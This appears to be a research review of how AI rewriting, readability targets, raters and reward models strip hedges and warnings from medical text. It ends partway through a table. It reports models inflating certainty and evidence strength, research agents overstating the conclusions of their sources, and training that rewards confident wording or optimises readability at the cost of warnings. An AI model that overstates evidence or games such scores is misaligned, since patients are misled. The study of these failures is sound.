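No exact repeat of this test on newer models has appeared, but Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a closely related one. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, they measured whether rewriting changed how certain a sentence sounded, using 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, half of which contained a marker of uncertainty. Five models, including small versions of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1, either paraphrased each sentence or rewrote it in simple language for a patient. Another model then compared the certainty of the original sentence with that of the new version.

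| Model | Certainty changed when paraphrasing | Certainty changed when simplifying for a patient |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.1% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 24.3% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.3% | 26.0% |

For four of the five models, simplifying changed the certainty less often than paraphrasing did, which is the opposite of what we would expect if easy language were the main cause of lost hedges. This is probably the best evidence that models overstate certainty for reasons other than readability, though Belem and colleagues did not set a grade-level target.

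When certainty did change in the X-ray sentences, four of the models raised it between 1.5 and 3 times as often as they lowered it. Llama 3.3 lowered it more often, even though it widened the most claims in Peters and Chin-Yee's test. The two studies measure different things, since a summary can extend a finding to everyone with a disease and still say "may".

Repeated rewriting made the problem worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the X-ray sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. A hospital could unintentionally rewrite a report several times, for example if one program summarises it, another simplifies it and a third shortens it for a phone screen.

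Larger models were not reliably better at preserving certainty. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 27.4% of the sentences when paraphrasing, close to the rate for the much smaller Haiku. GPT-5.4 changed 19.0%. When the models rewrote the full findings section of a report, certainty changed in only 2% to 5% of the sentences that could be matched to the original. That method does not count sentences that the rewrite left out, and Belem and colleagues have not yet validated it against human judgements.

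The judge for single sentences agreed with the average human rating somewhat more closely than a typical person did. But people agreed only weakly with each other about which of two texts sounded more certain, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

Prompting helped a little. When Belem and colleagues added instructions to preserve the meaning, invent nothing and keep the original level of certainty, the share of paraphrased scientific findings with changed certainty fell from 50.6% to 40.1%. The instruction about certainty made increases and decreases about equally common. The best temperature setting is less clear. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend a temperature of 0, which makes a model's output less random, because it reduced broad conclusions in their test, but Belem and colleagues found that it increased changes in certainty.

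Recent AI research assistants, which search for documents and write reports about them, have a similar weakness. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, October 2026) checked the main conclusions of such reports against the sources they cited. Claude Opus 5.5 materially overstated the evidence in about half of its conclusions, two GPT-5.6 models in roughly a quarter to a third, and Gemini Deep Research in at least 85%. The questions were not specifically medical, but *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering* describes GPT-5 as frequently inflating the strength of medical evidence. For example, GPT-5 answered "yes" when asked whether an operation that fixes the shoulder blade in place helps people with muscular dystrophy, even though it noted that no randomised trials existed.

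Models may drop qualifiers because they rate broad claims as more credible than people do. In *Generics in science communication* (2026), models rated generic scientific conclusions higher than laypeople or experts did, and ChatGPT-5 preferred generics for reporting science, while the human respondents disliked them. Another possibility is that raters favor confident text during training, which teaches models to produce it.

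Shortening can remove hedges too. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) examined transcripts of Japanese medical videos. Compressing them mostly removed conversational hedges, the hesitant phrases of ordinary speech. Formal hedges increased, but by less than conversational hedges fell. Some of the lost phrases were probably habits of speech, but others may have signaled to viewers that the speaker was guessing.

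### When the source already claims too much

A faithful simplification can still mislead if its source overstates the results. Researchers use the term "spin" for reporting that makes a treatment look better than the data allow. Yun and colleagues cite a study that found spin in about 60% of abstracts of trials whose main result was not statistically significant.

In one example, a breast cancer trial's published conclusion was that treatment A was "at least as effective" as the comparator. The confidence interval doesn't support this, because it includes a progression rate 14% higher on treatment A. Other researchers wrote a neutral version in which treatment A "was not more effective".

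Yun and colleagues used 30 such pairs of abstracts, all from cancer trials. They had 22 models turn each abstract into a plain-language summary for a fifth-grader. Three models then rated, from 0 to 10, how likely the treatment was to benefit patients according to each summary. Summaries of the spun abstracts scored 2.5, 3.6 or 4.3 points higher than summaries of the unspun ones, depending on which model did the rating. These gaps were close to those for the original abstracts, so the spin remained after simplification. The study could not establish whether simplifying had also made the spin stronger.

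The main weakness of this study is that no patient or other layperson read the summaries. The judges are also more easily swayed than people. In earlier research, clinicians and cancer researchers rated treatments only 0.71 points higher when they read the spun abstracts, while the 22 models rated the treatments 3.4 points higher on average when given the same abstracts. Patients might react less strongly than the models, or more strongly than the experts, who knew how to read a hazard ratio.

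Yun and colleagues repeated the test on 150 abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research, using GPT-4o to write the neutral versions. The gaps shrank to between 0.8 and 1.7 points. When they asked a model to look for spin before rating a treatment, the average gap for the cancer abstracts fell from 3.4 to 1.1. They did not test whether the same step would produce more honest summaries.

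Comparing a summary with its source abstract cannot reveal spin that both contain. To find it, someone has to compare the abstract's conclusion with its numbers, which is hard to do when the summary leaves the numbers out.

### A prompt that removes confidence intervals

Some systems remove statistics on purpose. SimpleText is a competition at CLEF, a European conference on evaluating language technology. Teams simplify text from reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that combines the results of medical studies. *Writerslogic at the CLEF 2026 SimpleText Track* (Condrey, 2026) describes the top-ranked system for single sentences. The system prompts Claude Sonnet 4 to keep the meaning and most of the words, replace jargon, and remove statistical details in parentheses, such as confidence intervals and risk ratios. Counts of studies and participants stay.

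This rule suits SARI, the measure the competition used to rank systems. SARI compares the words a system adds, keeps and deletes with the changes in a simplification written by people. The human versions here came from Cochrane's own plain-language summaries. According to Condrey, Cochrane's editorial guidelines tell writers to remove statistics in parentheses. A system that deletes them therefore matches the human text better and gets a higher score. The Flesch-Kincaid readability grade appears in the results, at 10.2, but did not decide the ranking.

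Condrey's system also wrote five versions of each sentence and chose one automatically. Keeping the original words counted for 40% of that choice, and the share of words from a list typical of Cochrane summaries, which includes "uncertain", counted for 15%. These criteria somewhat favored versions that kept doubt the source expressed in words.

The rule's effect varies widely with the result. One of Condrey's examples deletes a risk ratio of 0.20 with an interval from 0.12 to 0.32, which means the risk was 68% to 88% lower. A reader who sees only that the risk fell will underestimate this large and fairly precise benefit. In the breast cancer trial, the rule would delete the only sign that drug A might be worse. The prompt includes no instruction to put the meaning of an interval into words before removing it.

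Condrey's entry for whole documents, which used Llama 3.3 70B, produced output 28% as long as the source, compared with 73% for the sentence system. Condrey describes this output as too short to preserve the facts. Its grade was 9.9, only 0.3 lower than the sentence system's. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ, but cutting most of the text seems to have improved readability very little.

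### Disclaimers in chatbot answers and search summaries

Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025 and counted statements such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice". These appeared in 26.3% of answers from the one 2022 model tested, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 0.97% of answers from the 2025 models. All the testing took place in early 2025, so the study compares older and newer models rather than following one chatbot over time.

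Answers to questions about medication safety and drug interactions included disclaimers less often than those in any other category, at 2.5% across all the models. Sharma and colleagues also tested medical images and report that the disclaimer rate fell from 19.6% to 1.05%. The 1.05% figure looks too low, since their rates for the four 2025 models average about 10%, but that average is still a decline from 19.6%.

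Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) did count it in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, and their result was very different. They gave four models 227 real questions from patients with undiagnosed symptoms. In 97% of the 908 answers, the model indicated that the patient should consult a professional, and the advice was more pressing when the case was more urgent. GPT-4o did most of the rating, and its ratings had moderate to substantial agreement with doctors' ratings.

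The two results fit together if models have stopped describing their own limits but still send people to doctors. That may be a small loss, because "I am an AI" is boilerplate that doesn't change what the reader does, unlike a caveat such as "go to the emergency department now." Disclaimers also persist in some cases. In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet included a health disclaimer in every written answer about back pain, but Claude included none when the questions involved images.

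Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above its search results, raise a question about where caveats are placed. Google says the summaries tell people when to seek expert advice. Gregory disputes this in a Guardian story, *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*. According to the version in the Irish Examiner, users see no disclaimer when they are first shown medical advice. One appears only if they click "Show more", and then it is below the extra advice, in smaller and lighter type. Search Engine Journal reports that Google, responding to an earlier Guardian investigation, said the summaries it could assess linked to reputable sources and recommended expert advice.

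Readability has little to do with either case. Sharma and colleagues did not ask for simple text, and a readability formula would not penalise a short disclaimer. "I am not a doctor" has a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 0.5, so adding it to most answers would improve the score. In Google's case, the dispute is about position, size and colour, which these formulas do not measure. Sharma and colleagues could not establish why disclaimers became less common, because companies do not publish changes to their models.

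### What hedges do for readers

Writers sometimes remove hedges because they fear that readers will stop trusting the text, but the best-known experiments suggest that this fear is exaggerated. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, by Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020), reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the text expressed uncertainty in words rather than numbers. The topics included migration and global warming, so the result may not carry over to a patient deciding about treatment. It does suggest that numerical ranges, which Condrey's prompt deletes, reduce trust very little.

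In *When science becomes too easy*, published in 2017, Lisa Scharrer and colleagues gave laypeople articles written for the public and articles written for experts. Readers agreed more with the claims in the popular articles and were more confident in their own judgement of those claims. Real popular articles differ from expert ones in several ways, possibly including fewer hedges, so the study can't show that easy wording alone caused this. If it did, a leaflet could keep every qualifier and still leave some patients too sure that they don't need to ask a doctor.

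Hedged wording can still sound confident to readers. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people 15 chatbot answers about problems such as chest pain and rashes. Participants tended to find the chatbot confident whether its wording was firm or tentative. One tentative answer told a person with a headache and disturbed vision that it was "probably just eye strain or dehydration". Denecke and Gabarron had labelled this answer inaccurate, but 36% of participants thought it was accurate. The word "probably" is a hedge, but it doesn't tell the reader what signs to watch for or why they might need to call someone.

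Disclaimers had no consistent effect on whether people said they would seek a second opinion. Depending on the scenario, 50% to 89% of people said they would when the answer had a disclaimer, compared with about 41% to 88% when it didn't. This is weak evidence, because the answers differed in much more than the disclaimer, everyone saw them in the same order, and nobody had to act on them. The 89% was for an answer that called heartburn "never dangerous", so participants were probably reacting to the bad advice.

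### When qualifiers bury the warning

There is a reasonable case for removing many qualifiers. A reader has limited attention, and a text that hedges every sentence gives no clue as to which doubt matters. Compare two warnings for the same tablet:

> This medicine may be linked to muscle pain in some patients, and the pain could be a sign of a potentially serious problem.

> Muscle pain can be a sign of serious harm. If you get it, stop the pills and call us today.

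Counting hedges would favour the first warning, which has six or seven but no instruction. The second warning is better because it includes an instruction for the patient, even though it keeps only one hedge, "can be".

A generic disclaimer that a chatbot attaches to nearly every answer also gives the reader no information about that particular answer. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* tested this on ten invented eye emergencies. For DeepSeek R1, the share of answers with a disclaimer had almost no correlation with the share that were potentially harmful. Reis and colleagues found the wording of referrals more useful, since urgent cases more often drew urgent advice. Denecke and Gabarron likewise recommend warnings that are specific to the symptom and include an action, rather than generic disclaimers.

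This argument justifies cutting a qualifier only when it makes no difference to the reader's decision, not because it is long. Most patients don't need the hazard ratio in the breast cancer trial, but a woman choosing between the two drugs needs to know that the trial did not show that either works better. If she believes that drug A works better, she may accept side effects or costs for a benefit that nobody has shown.

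Removing "may" can make a treatment's side effects seem more certain than they are, as well as its benefits, and both errors can cause harm. Someone who reads that a blood thinner "causes bleeding" might stop taking it and have a stroke. A useful sentence would give the chance of serious bleeding, the signs to watch for and the instruction not to stop the drug without calling the clinic.

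## What raters reward when they judge professionalism

People score medical text on how professional it seems as well as how readable it is. Researchers use "professional" for three different measures, and each affects caveats differently.

### Three measures with one name

The professional score is the percentage of a text's words that appear on a list of 2,058 terms from a Harvard medical dictionary. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) define it in *REPQA*, a test of how clearly language models answer patients' questions. They treat text with a lower score as more readable, and they also use the score to train models.

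A trained professionalism rater is a program that estimates how much expertise a text demands. Zhuang, Peng and colleagues (2025) built one for *Meta-rater*, a method of choosing training data for language models. They had Llama 3.3 70B rate 500,000 texts on a five-point scale, then trained a smaller model on those ratings. They treat a high rating as good because they want models to learn from textbooks and research articles. Belem and colleagues tested the same rater as a measure of reading difficulty and took a high rating to mean a harder text.

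Perceived professionalism is how competent, polished and authoritative a text seems to a reader. Researchers tend to measure it indirectly, by asking raters which answer they prefer or how much they trust each one. Those ratings also reflect other things, such as whether the answer seems correct.

The table shows how the three measures can diverge on one short warning. The professional scores are based on the assumption that the list includes "ibuprofen", "warfarin" and "haemorrhage" but none of the other words. The last two columns are predictions.

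| Version | Professional score | Expertise demanded | Likely impression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not take ibuprofen with warfarin. The two together can cause serious bleeding. | 15.4% | Some | Plain |
| Do not take ibuprofen with warfarin, a drug that thins your blood. The two together can cause serious bleeding. | 10.5% | A little less | Plain and helpful |
| Concomitant ibuprofen and warfarin therapy is associated with haemorrhage. | 33.3% | Most | Authoritative |
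| These tablets offer fast, dependable relief. Our team is committed to your safety and comfort. | 0% | Least | Polished |

The last two versions have the worst and best professionalism scores, but a reader could find both more professional than the first. Only the last version omits the warning.

The professional score favours removing the names of drugs and diseases. Explaining warfarin lowers the first version's score from 15.4% to 10.5%, because the explanation adds plain words. Replacing "warfarin" with "some medicines" lowers it further, to 7.1%, but leaves the patient without the name they need. Words that express doubt, such as "may", do not raise the score because they are not medical terms. The incentive to remove names is also weak in a long text, since one drug name adds only half a percentage point in a 200-word leaflet.

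A writer who wanted a high rating from the trained rater would probably keep the drug names but would also have a reason to add jargon. Perceived professionalism is harder to predict, because a rater could admire a precise drug name or find it off-putting, and might not notice that the warning was missing.

People seem to distinguish between easy text and polished text. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries*, Im and Färber (2026) asked scientists from other fields to compare summaries of computing papers with versions that GPT-4o-mini had simplified. The scientists found the simplified version easier to understand in 73 of 92 comparisons, but more natural in only 36. One thought "chosen limit" sounded informal beside the original "arbitrary threshold". Plain wording may therefore make a text seem less polished even when it helps the reader.

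Computing experts then edited 47 of the summaries under instructions to keep necessary technical terms and the strength of each claim. Their versions had a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 13.0, compared with 12.1 for the model's. The readers did not rate the edited versions, so the study can't show whether they would have preferred the extra precision.

### Less complete answers that psychiatrists preferred

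The clearest case of raters preferring less complete medical text comes from psychiatry. In *Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions*, Hish, Nagendran and Compton (2026) compared ChatGPT with MIND, a system they had built to answer from patient education materials. Both systems were told to answer questions about the antidepressant escitalopram in fewer than 100 words and in a style an average layperson could understand. Ten psychiatrists rated the answers to 38 questions without knowing which system had written each answer.

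| Measure | ChatGPT | MIND |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 45 words | 84 words |
| Flesch-Kincaid grade | 8.8 | 11.2 |
| Rated accurate | 78.9% | 71.6% |
| Rated complete | 56.3% | 70.3% |
| Rated safe | 83.4% | 83.9% |
| Preferred | 57.6% | 42.4% |

This result is relevant to caveats because Hish and colleagues told the psychiatrists that a complete answer might, for example, acknowledge uncertainty and relevant context. The safety ratings are less informative because a safe answer only had to avoid harmful recommendations, so one that left out a warning could still count as safe.

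The psychiatrists may have preferred ChatGPT's answers because they were shorter, easier to read or, in the psychiatrists' view, more often accurate. The study can't separate these reasons, and nobody asked them about professionalism itself. Hish and colleagues suggest that accuracy and completeness may conflict, since a more detailed answer gives a rater more to disagree with.

The 57.6% preference was also unevenly shared among the psychiatrists, who agreed only slightly with each other (Kendall's W was 0.110, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement). The four early-career psychiatrists chose ChatGPT's answer 71.7% of the time. The rate for the other six works out at about 48%, so the overall preference for ChatGPT comes entirely from those four.

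MIND is Hish and colleagues' own system, so they had an interest in the result. Psychiatrists' preference for ChatGPT went against that interest, which makes the finding somewhat more credible, while the finding on completeness favoured MIND. The team's automated rating put MIND ahead on all six criteria, including clarity, although ChatGPT's answers were more than two grade levels easier to read.

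MIND also failed to answer 12 of the original 50 questions, and the team dropped these from the comparison. It generally could not answer questions about drug interactions, so the results provide little evidence about one of the topics where a missing caveat could do the most harm.

### When raters prefer longer answers

In many other comparisons, raters prefer the longer and more complete answer. *Physician vs. AI-generated messages in urology* (Robinson, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) compared answers from four urologists and two chatbots based on GPT-4 to 20 common patient questions about an enlarged prostate. Five men aged 56 to 82 with no medical training ranked the six answers to each question from 1 (best) to 6. The chatbots' average rank was 2.6 and the urologists' was 3.9.

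Two specialists judged the same answers against a key. They rated 55% of the chatbots' answers comprehensive and 18% incomplete, compared with 5% and 53% of the urologists' answers. Accuracy was about the same for both. In this study, the laymen preferred the chatbots' answers and the specialists rated them more complete, but only five laymen took part, and four of them had a master's degree.

The chatbots' answers were much longer, with a median of about 300 words for ChatGPT. Robinson and colleagues found that longer answers tended to get better ratings but did not test whether length was the reason. The volunteers might have valued the extra content, the warmer tone or the signs of effort. They could also spot an omission more easily than a patient with a single leaflet, because they saw six answers side by side.

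The researchers also removed cautionary boilerplate, such as "Consult a healthcare provider to determine the best course of action", from some of the chatbots' answers before anyone rated them, because it might have revealed that a chatbot had written them. The study therefore can't show whether the volunteers would have marked an answer down for caution.

Richter, Buszello and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a review of ten studies, none of which was a randomised trial. Models wrote longer and more informative replies than doctors, and raters found the models more empathetic in five of six direct comparisons. The models' replies were sometimes harder for patients with low literacy to read.

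The psychiatry and urology results may differ because the alternatives were different. The urologists' answers were often incomplete by the specialists' standard, and a longer answer could fix that. The psychiatrists compared two short answers that they usually considered safe, so they may have seen less value in an extra 39 words. The raters also differed, since doctors judging a text for patients already know what it leaves out.

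Automated scoring no longer simply favours longer answers. AI developers often score a model's answers with a reward model, which is another model trained on preference judgements. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school maths questions, using correct answers of about 170 words and padded versions of about 480. An older model scored the padded answers higher. Several newer ones scored them lower, and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Fein and colleagues think efforts to remove the earlier bias went too far. A reward model with the newer bias might also mark down a medical answer because its warnings make it longer, although nobody tested this.

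### Confident wording and unnoticed errors

In 2023, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo showed in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* that confident wording can hide factual errors from human raters. They used hidden instructions to make several early chatbots write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides in different styles. One instruction told the chatbot to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and another told it to be "cautious, defensive and uncertain".

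Paid online raters marked the errors in the answers, and the three researchers carefully checked a subset. The raters missed more factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was largest for assertive answers. The raters found more factual errors in the cautious answers than in answers in the chatbots' normal style, but the researchers found fewer.

Other raters scored the overall quality of the answers, which correlated with how assertive (0.68) and how complex (0.53) the answers seemed. These correlations can't show that assertive wording caused the better scores, because good answers may also sound more assertive. The cautious style was also extreme, since the chatbot was told to write as if it were unfamiliar with the topic. That is quite different from writing that a drug "may cause bleeding in some patients".

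Hosking and colleagues did not test medical text, but Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) later did in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*. They took patients' questions and doctors' replies from an online health service and had GPT-3 answer the same questions. Four doctors checked the AI answers for accuracy. In one experiment, 96 laypeople rated a mixture of answers without knowing who had written them.

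| Rating by laypeople | Doctors' answers | Accurate AI answers | Less accurate AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

The less accurate AI answers did at least as well as the doctors' answers on every row, though none of these differences was statistically significant. "Less accurate" is a broad category that includes answers most of the four doctors marked only as "maybe" accurate. GPT-3 is also very old, and newer models make fewer errors, but this experiment gives little reason to expect laypeople to spot the ones that remain.

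Length is unlikely to explain the ratings, since all three groups of answers averaged between 40 and 47 words. Flesch Reading Ease scores didn't differ significantly either, yet participants said they understood the AI answers better. Polish is a plausible explanation. In one of the paper's examples, a football player asks how to tape his fingers to prevent injury. The doctor's reply has several typing errors, but it warns that a tight ring of tape can cut off circulation and tells him to seek medical attention for an injured finger. GPT-3's reply is smoothly written but omits both points. The averages can't show how participants would have rated this pair, but a rater who judged by polish would choose GPT-3's reply.

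In a survey reported in *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025), some respondents said that the presentation and objective tone of AI answers increased their trust. Others distrusted AI whatever it wrote, or missed the human touch.

Doctors' judgements can also depend on who they think wrote a text. In a study by Shekar and colleagues, three doctors who knew which answers came from AI rated them as less complete than answers written by doctors. Six other doctors who did not know the source found no significant difference. With so few raters, Shekar and colleagues can't rule out that the two groups had different standards. Still, the result suggests that researchers should hide the source when they ask experts whether a leaflet is complete.

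### How judges treat hedged answers

Human judges who can check the facts seem to ignore hedges. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), nine people who were shown the correct answers marked responses to general knowledge questions as right or wrong. Their accuracy was 87.3% for plain responses and 87.0% for responses with phrases such as "I'm not sure". Patients don't have the correct answers to check against, so they may rely more on how confident a text sounds.

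Most of the language models in the same study marked hedged answers down, even when they had the answer key. GPT-4o recognised 92.7% of one set of correct answers when they were plain but only 73.7% when they were hedged. A small Llama model fell from 95.0% to 47.8%. GPT-4 Turbo, however, did slightly better on the hedged answers in that set.

Newer models still favour confident writing. For *Style over Substance?* (2026), Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 research papers in two styles, one more confident and one more hedged. Six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then reviewed the papers and consistently favoured the confident versions.

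Some of that preference may be reasonable. The hedged papers had 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the originals, and some of the hedges weaken the claims. In an example from the study's introduction, a method that works "while preserving" a paper's content becomes one that works "while seeking to preserve" it. A reviewer could fairly give the first version more credit. Macharla Vasu and colleagues checked that the rewrites kept the scientific content, but the hedged versions matched the originals least closely on a test of factual consistency.

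A study of job interview answers found a similar result. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025) had seven models score pairs of answers with equivalent content. The confident answers averaged 3.28 on a five-point scale, and the hedged ones averaged 2.61, about 20% lower.

The reward models that Fein and colleagues tested are more worrying, because developers use such models to train other models. All five preferred a plain wrong answer to the same answer prefaced with "I'm not entirely sure". When the hedge was on the correct answer instead, their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. A model trained on such scores would learn to sound certain even when it was wrong.

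None of these experiments used patient leaflets, and most tested hedges about the writer's own knowledge. "I'm not sure, but I think this drug is safe" might reasonably worry a reader. A judge who dislikes that sentence might have no objection to "This drug is safe for most people, but not if you have kidney disease", which expresses no doubt. The evidence that judges penalise uncertainty is therefore stronger than the evidence that they penalise caveats in general.

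Marking down a hedged statement can also be the right response. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which people decided whether to accept an AI partner's statements. When the researchers added hedges only to wrong statements, acceptance of those statements fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of correct ones hardly changed. When the AI chose where to hedge, it sometimes hedged correct statements, and acceptance of these fell from 87% to 49%. The overall drop for correct statements was not statistically significant (p = 0.09), but it makes sense that hedges help readers only when the claim is doubtful and otherwise mislead them.

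Raters can favor both completeness and confidence. Suppose one answer about a new drug gives its benefits, dose and side effects in firm language, and another gives the same information but adds that nobody has tested the drug in pregnancy. Raters might prefer both to a two-line reply because they are more detailed, yet still choose the first over the second because it sounds more confident. Training a model on these choices could produce text that covers every topic but understates what doctors don't know.

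A judge with specific criteria can reward specific statements of uncertainty rather than generic disclaimers. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) rates from 1 to 5 how well a model handles uncertainty. A general "please consult a doctor" gets 2, and naming the source of the uncertainty, such as a missing chest X-ray, gets 3. To get 5, an answer must separate what is established from what is probable or possible, and suggest a sensible next step where one is relevant.

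*InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025) applies the same idea to individual questions. In one example, a user asks for a definitive statement that saffron tea helps mild depression. The scoring list deducts 10 points for claiming that the tea works as well as antidepressants. It adds 8 points for explaining that saffron may support mood but is not enough treatment on its own, and 6 for advising the user to consult a health professional before using it for depression. The original model overstated the evidence and lost the 10 points, while a version trained on such lists avoided the claim and included both qualifications.

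## Training and prompting models to hit a readability score

A readability formula has little effect on a leaflet if a hospital runs it once on the finished text. It has far more influence when a program uses it to choose between drafts, or when developers use it to train the model that writes them. A measure tends to become less reliable once people aim for it, a problem economists call Goodhart's law. A careful writer lowers a text's reading grade only with changes that help the reader, but an automatic search will use whatever changes lower it most easily, which may include deleting warnings.

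### Four levels of pressure

The table lists four uses of a readability score, from the least pressure on the text to the most.

| Use of the score | What it can change |
|---|---|
| Reporting the score of a finished text | Nothing, unless an editor acts on it |
| Prompting a model for a grade | One draft, which may miss the grade |
| Rewriting until the text passes | Which of several drafts the patient sees |
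| Reinforcement learning | The model itself, and so all its later answers |

Prompting a model to simplify medical text can have little effect on its reading level. *Medical Knowledge Simplification for Patients in the Era of LLMs* (Kafle, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which text about a respiratory condition stayed between the 12th and 14th grade levels even after an explicit request to simplify it.

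A program that generates drafts until one meets a readability target can lose warnings through selection alone. Suppose a model keeps an important warning in 90% of its drafts. Drafts with the warning meet the grade-level target 40% of the time, and drafts without it meet the target 80% of the time. If the program accepts the first draft that passes, about 18% of accepted texts will lack the warning, compared with 10% of all drafts. If the warning is short and plain enough to improve the score, selection will instead favour drafts that keep it.

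In reinforcement learning, a program scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This repeats the selection over thousands of answers. In the example, the 90% would itself start to fall, because the model would learn to write passing drafts more often.

This ranking is based on how much each use could change a text, but the details of a particular case can reverse the order. For example, a prompt that asks for a first-grade text in 50 words may remove more content than training a model towards a moderate grade level.

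### A program that rewrites until the score passes

Kafle and colleagues built MediClear, a system that answers patients' questions about diabetes. It finds relevant passages from sources such as Diabetes Australia and the World Health Organization, and GPT-4o-mini uses them to write an answer. The prompt sets a maximum sentence length and supplies about 30 plain replacements for clinical terms. A program then calculates the answer's Flesch-Kincaid and SMOG grades. If the answer is above grade 6, the program determines whether long sentences or difficult words are mainly responsible and prompts the model to fix that problem. After three attempts, it returns the best answer.

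On 30 general questions, the answers averaged grade 4.3, and all but one met the Flesch-Kincaid target. Answers from the same passages without the simplification rules averaged grade 7.1. Asking for a specific correction is sensible because "shorten the sentences" should be less likely to make a model delete content than "make this simpler." However, the program checks only readability at each attempt, so an answer that has lost a warning about kidney disease can pass as easily as one that has kept it, or more easily.

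The list of replacements can also remove an important distinction. It changes "glycated haemoglobin" to "blood sugar test", but glycated haemoglobin reflects a patient's average blood sugar over roughly the past two to three months, while a finger-prick test shows the level at that moment. A patient who reads "have a blood sugar test every three months" might think their home tests are enough. This is easy to correct because the list is short enough for a clinician to read in full.

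MediClear counts each bullet point as a sentence to correct a known problem with how standard software scores lists. This is reasonable, but it can lower a text's grade level by about three, as with the list of warning signs discussed earlier, which can be enough to make the text pass.

Ten people tried MediClear and rated how easy, trustworthy and satisfactory its answers were. In 45 of their 49 responses, they said they would use it again. Those ratings are encouraging about the style of the answers but provide little evidence of whether they were complete.

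### What REPQA tests and rewards

REPQA, by Qiu and colleagues, is the most detailed example of training on readability scores in this field. Its 533 questions and reference answers come from 27 public health sources on topics such as diabetes, HIV, smoking and sleep, and specialists in nursing and public health reviewed them. The published percentages imply that 159 questions ask for a suggestion, 169 for a fact, 67 for a definition and 138 for a rationale.

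To check what an answer conveys, Qiu and colleagues had a language model write a multiple-choice question from each reference answer. A second model had to be able to answer the question from the reference but not from an unrelated text. A new answer counts as accurate if a model can use it to answer the question.

Like other question-answering checks, this one can detect the loss of a specific piece of information, but it tests only one piece per answer. Suppose a reference answer says that a drug lowers cholesterol and that pregnant women should not take it. If the multiple-choice question is about cholesterol, an answer can omit the pregnancy warning and still count as accurate.

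For training, the team collected another 36,060 questions. The reward signal, which is the number the model learns to increase, consists of three penalties:

- the distance between the answer's Flesch-Kincaid grade and 6, with a weight of 1
- the professional score, or percentage of medical terms, with a weight of 1
- a penalty for trivial answers, with a weight of 50

A language model judges whether an answer is trivial, such as "I do not have enough information" or a rephrasing of the question. Without the penalty for trivial answers, the model writing the answers could score well with easy sentences that contain no useful information for the patient. One trivial answer is penalized 50 times as heavily as missing the target by one grade. But a useful answer can still omit its most important exception, and none of the three penalties would account for that.

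Penalising distance from grade 6 is safer than rewarding ever lower grades. Of the three versions of the tablet instructions discussed earlier, the one with no warning has the lowest grade, at 0.8. Under REPQA's grade penalty, that version does worst because it is 5.2 grades from the target, while the original does best at 1.1 grades away. A model still has an incentive to delete content when a text is well above grade 6, because almost any cut that lowers the grade improves the reward.

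### How the training works

Qiu and colleagues used a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares a model's answers with each other:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same question.
2. A program calculates the reward for each answer.
3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The result is called the advantage.
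4. The training makes the words in answers with a positive advantage more likely, and the words in answers with a negative advantage less likely.
5. The process repeats with new questions.

In ordinary GRPO, every word in an answer has the same advantage. A medical term in an otherwise plain answer therefore gets as much credit as the plain words around it. Qiu and colleagues wanted to penalise the medical terms themselves, so they developed a token-level version. (A token is a word or part of a word.) For the professional score, a medical term has a weight of 3 and any other token has a weight of 1:

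> token reward = answer's reward × token's weight ÷ average weight in the answer
>
> advantage = (token reward − group's average reward) ÷ group's standard deviation

The grade penalty still applies equally to the whole answer.

This invented example treats each word as one token and uses only the professional score. The model writes four answers of 25 words each. Two contain one medical term each, for a professional score of 4%, and two contain two terms each, for a score of 8%. The rewards are −4, −4, −8 and −8, with an average of −6 and a standard deviation of 2.

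| Word | Advantage in ordinary GRPO | Advantage in the token-level version |
|---|---|---|
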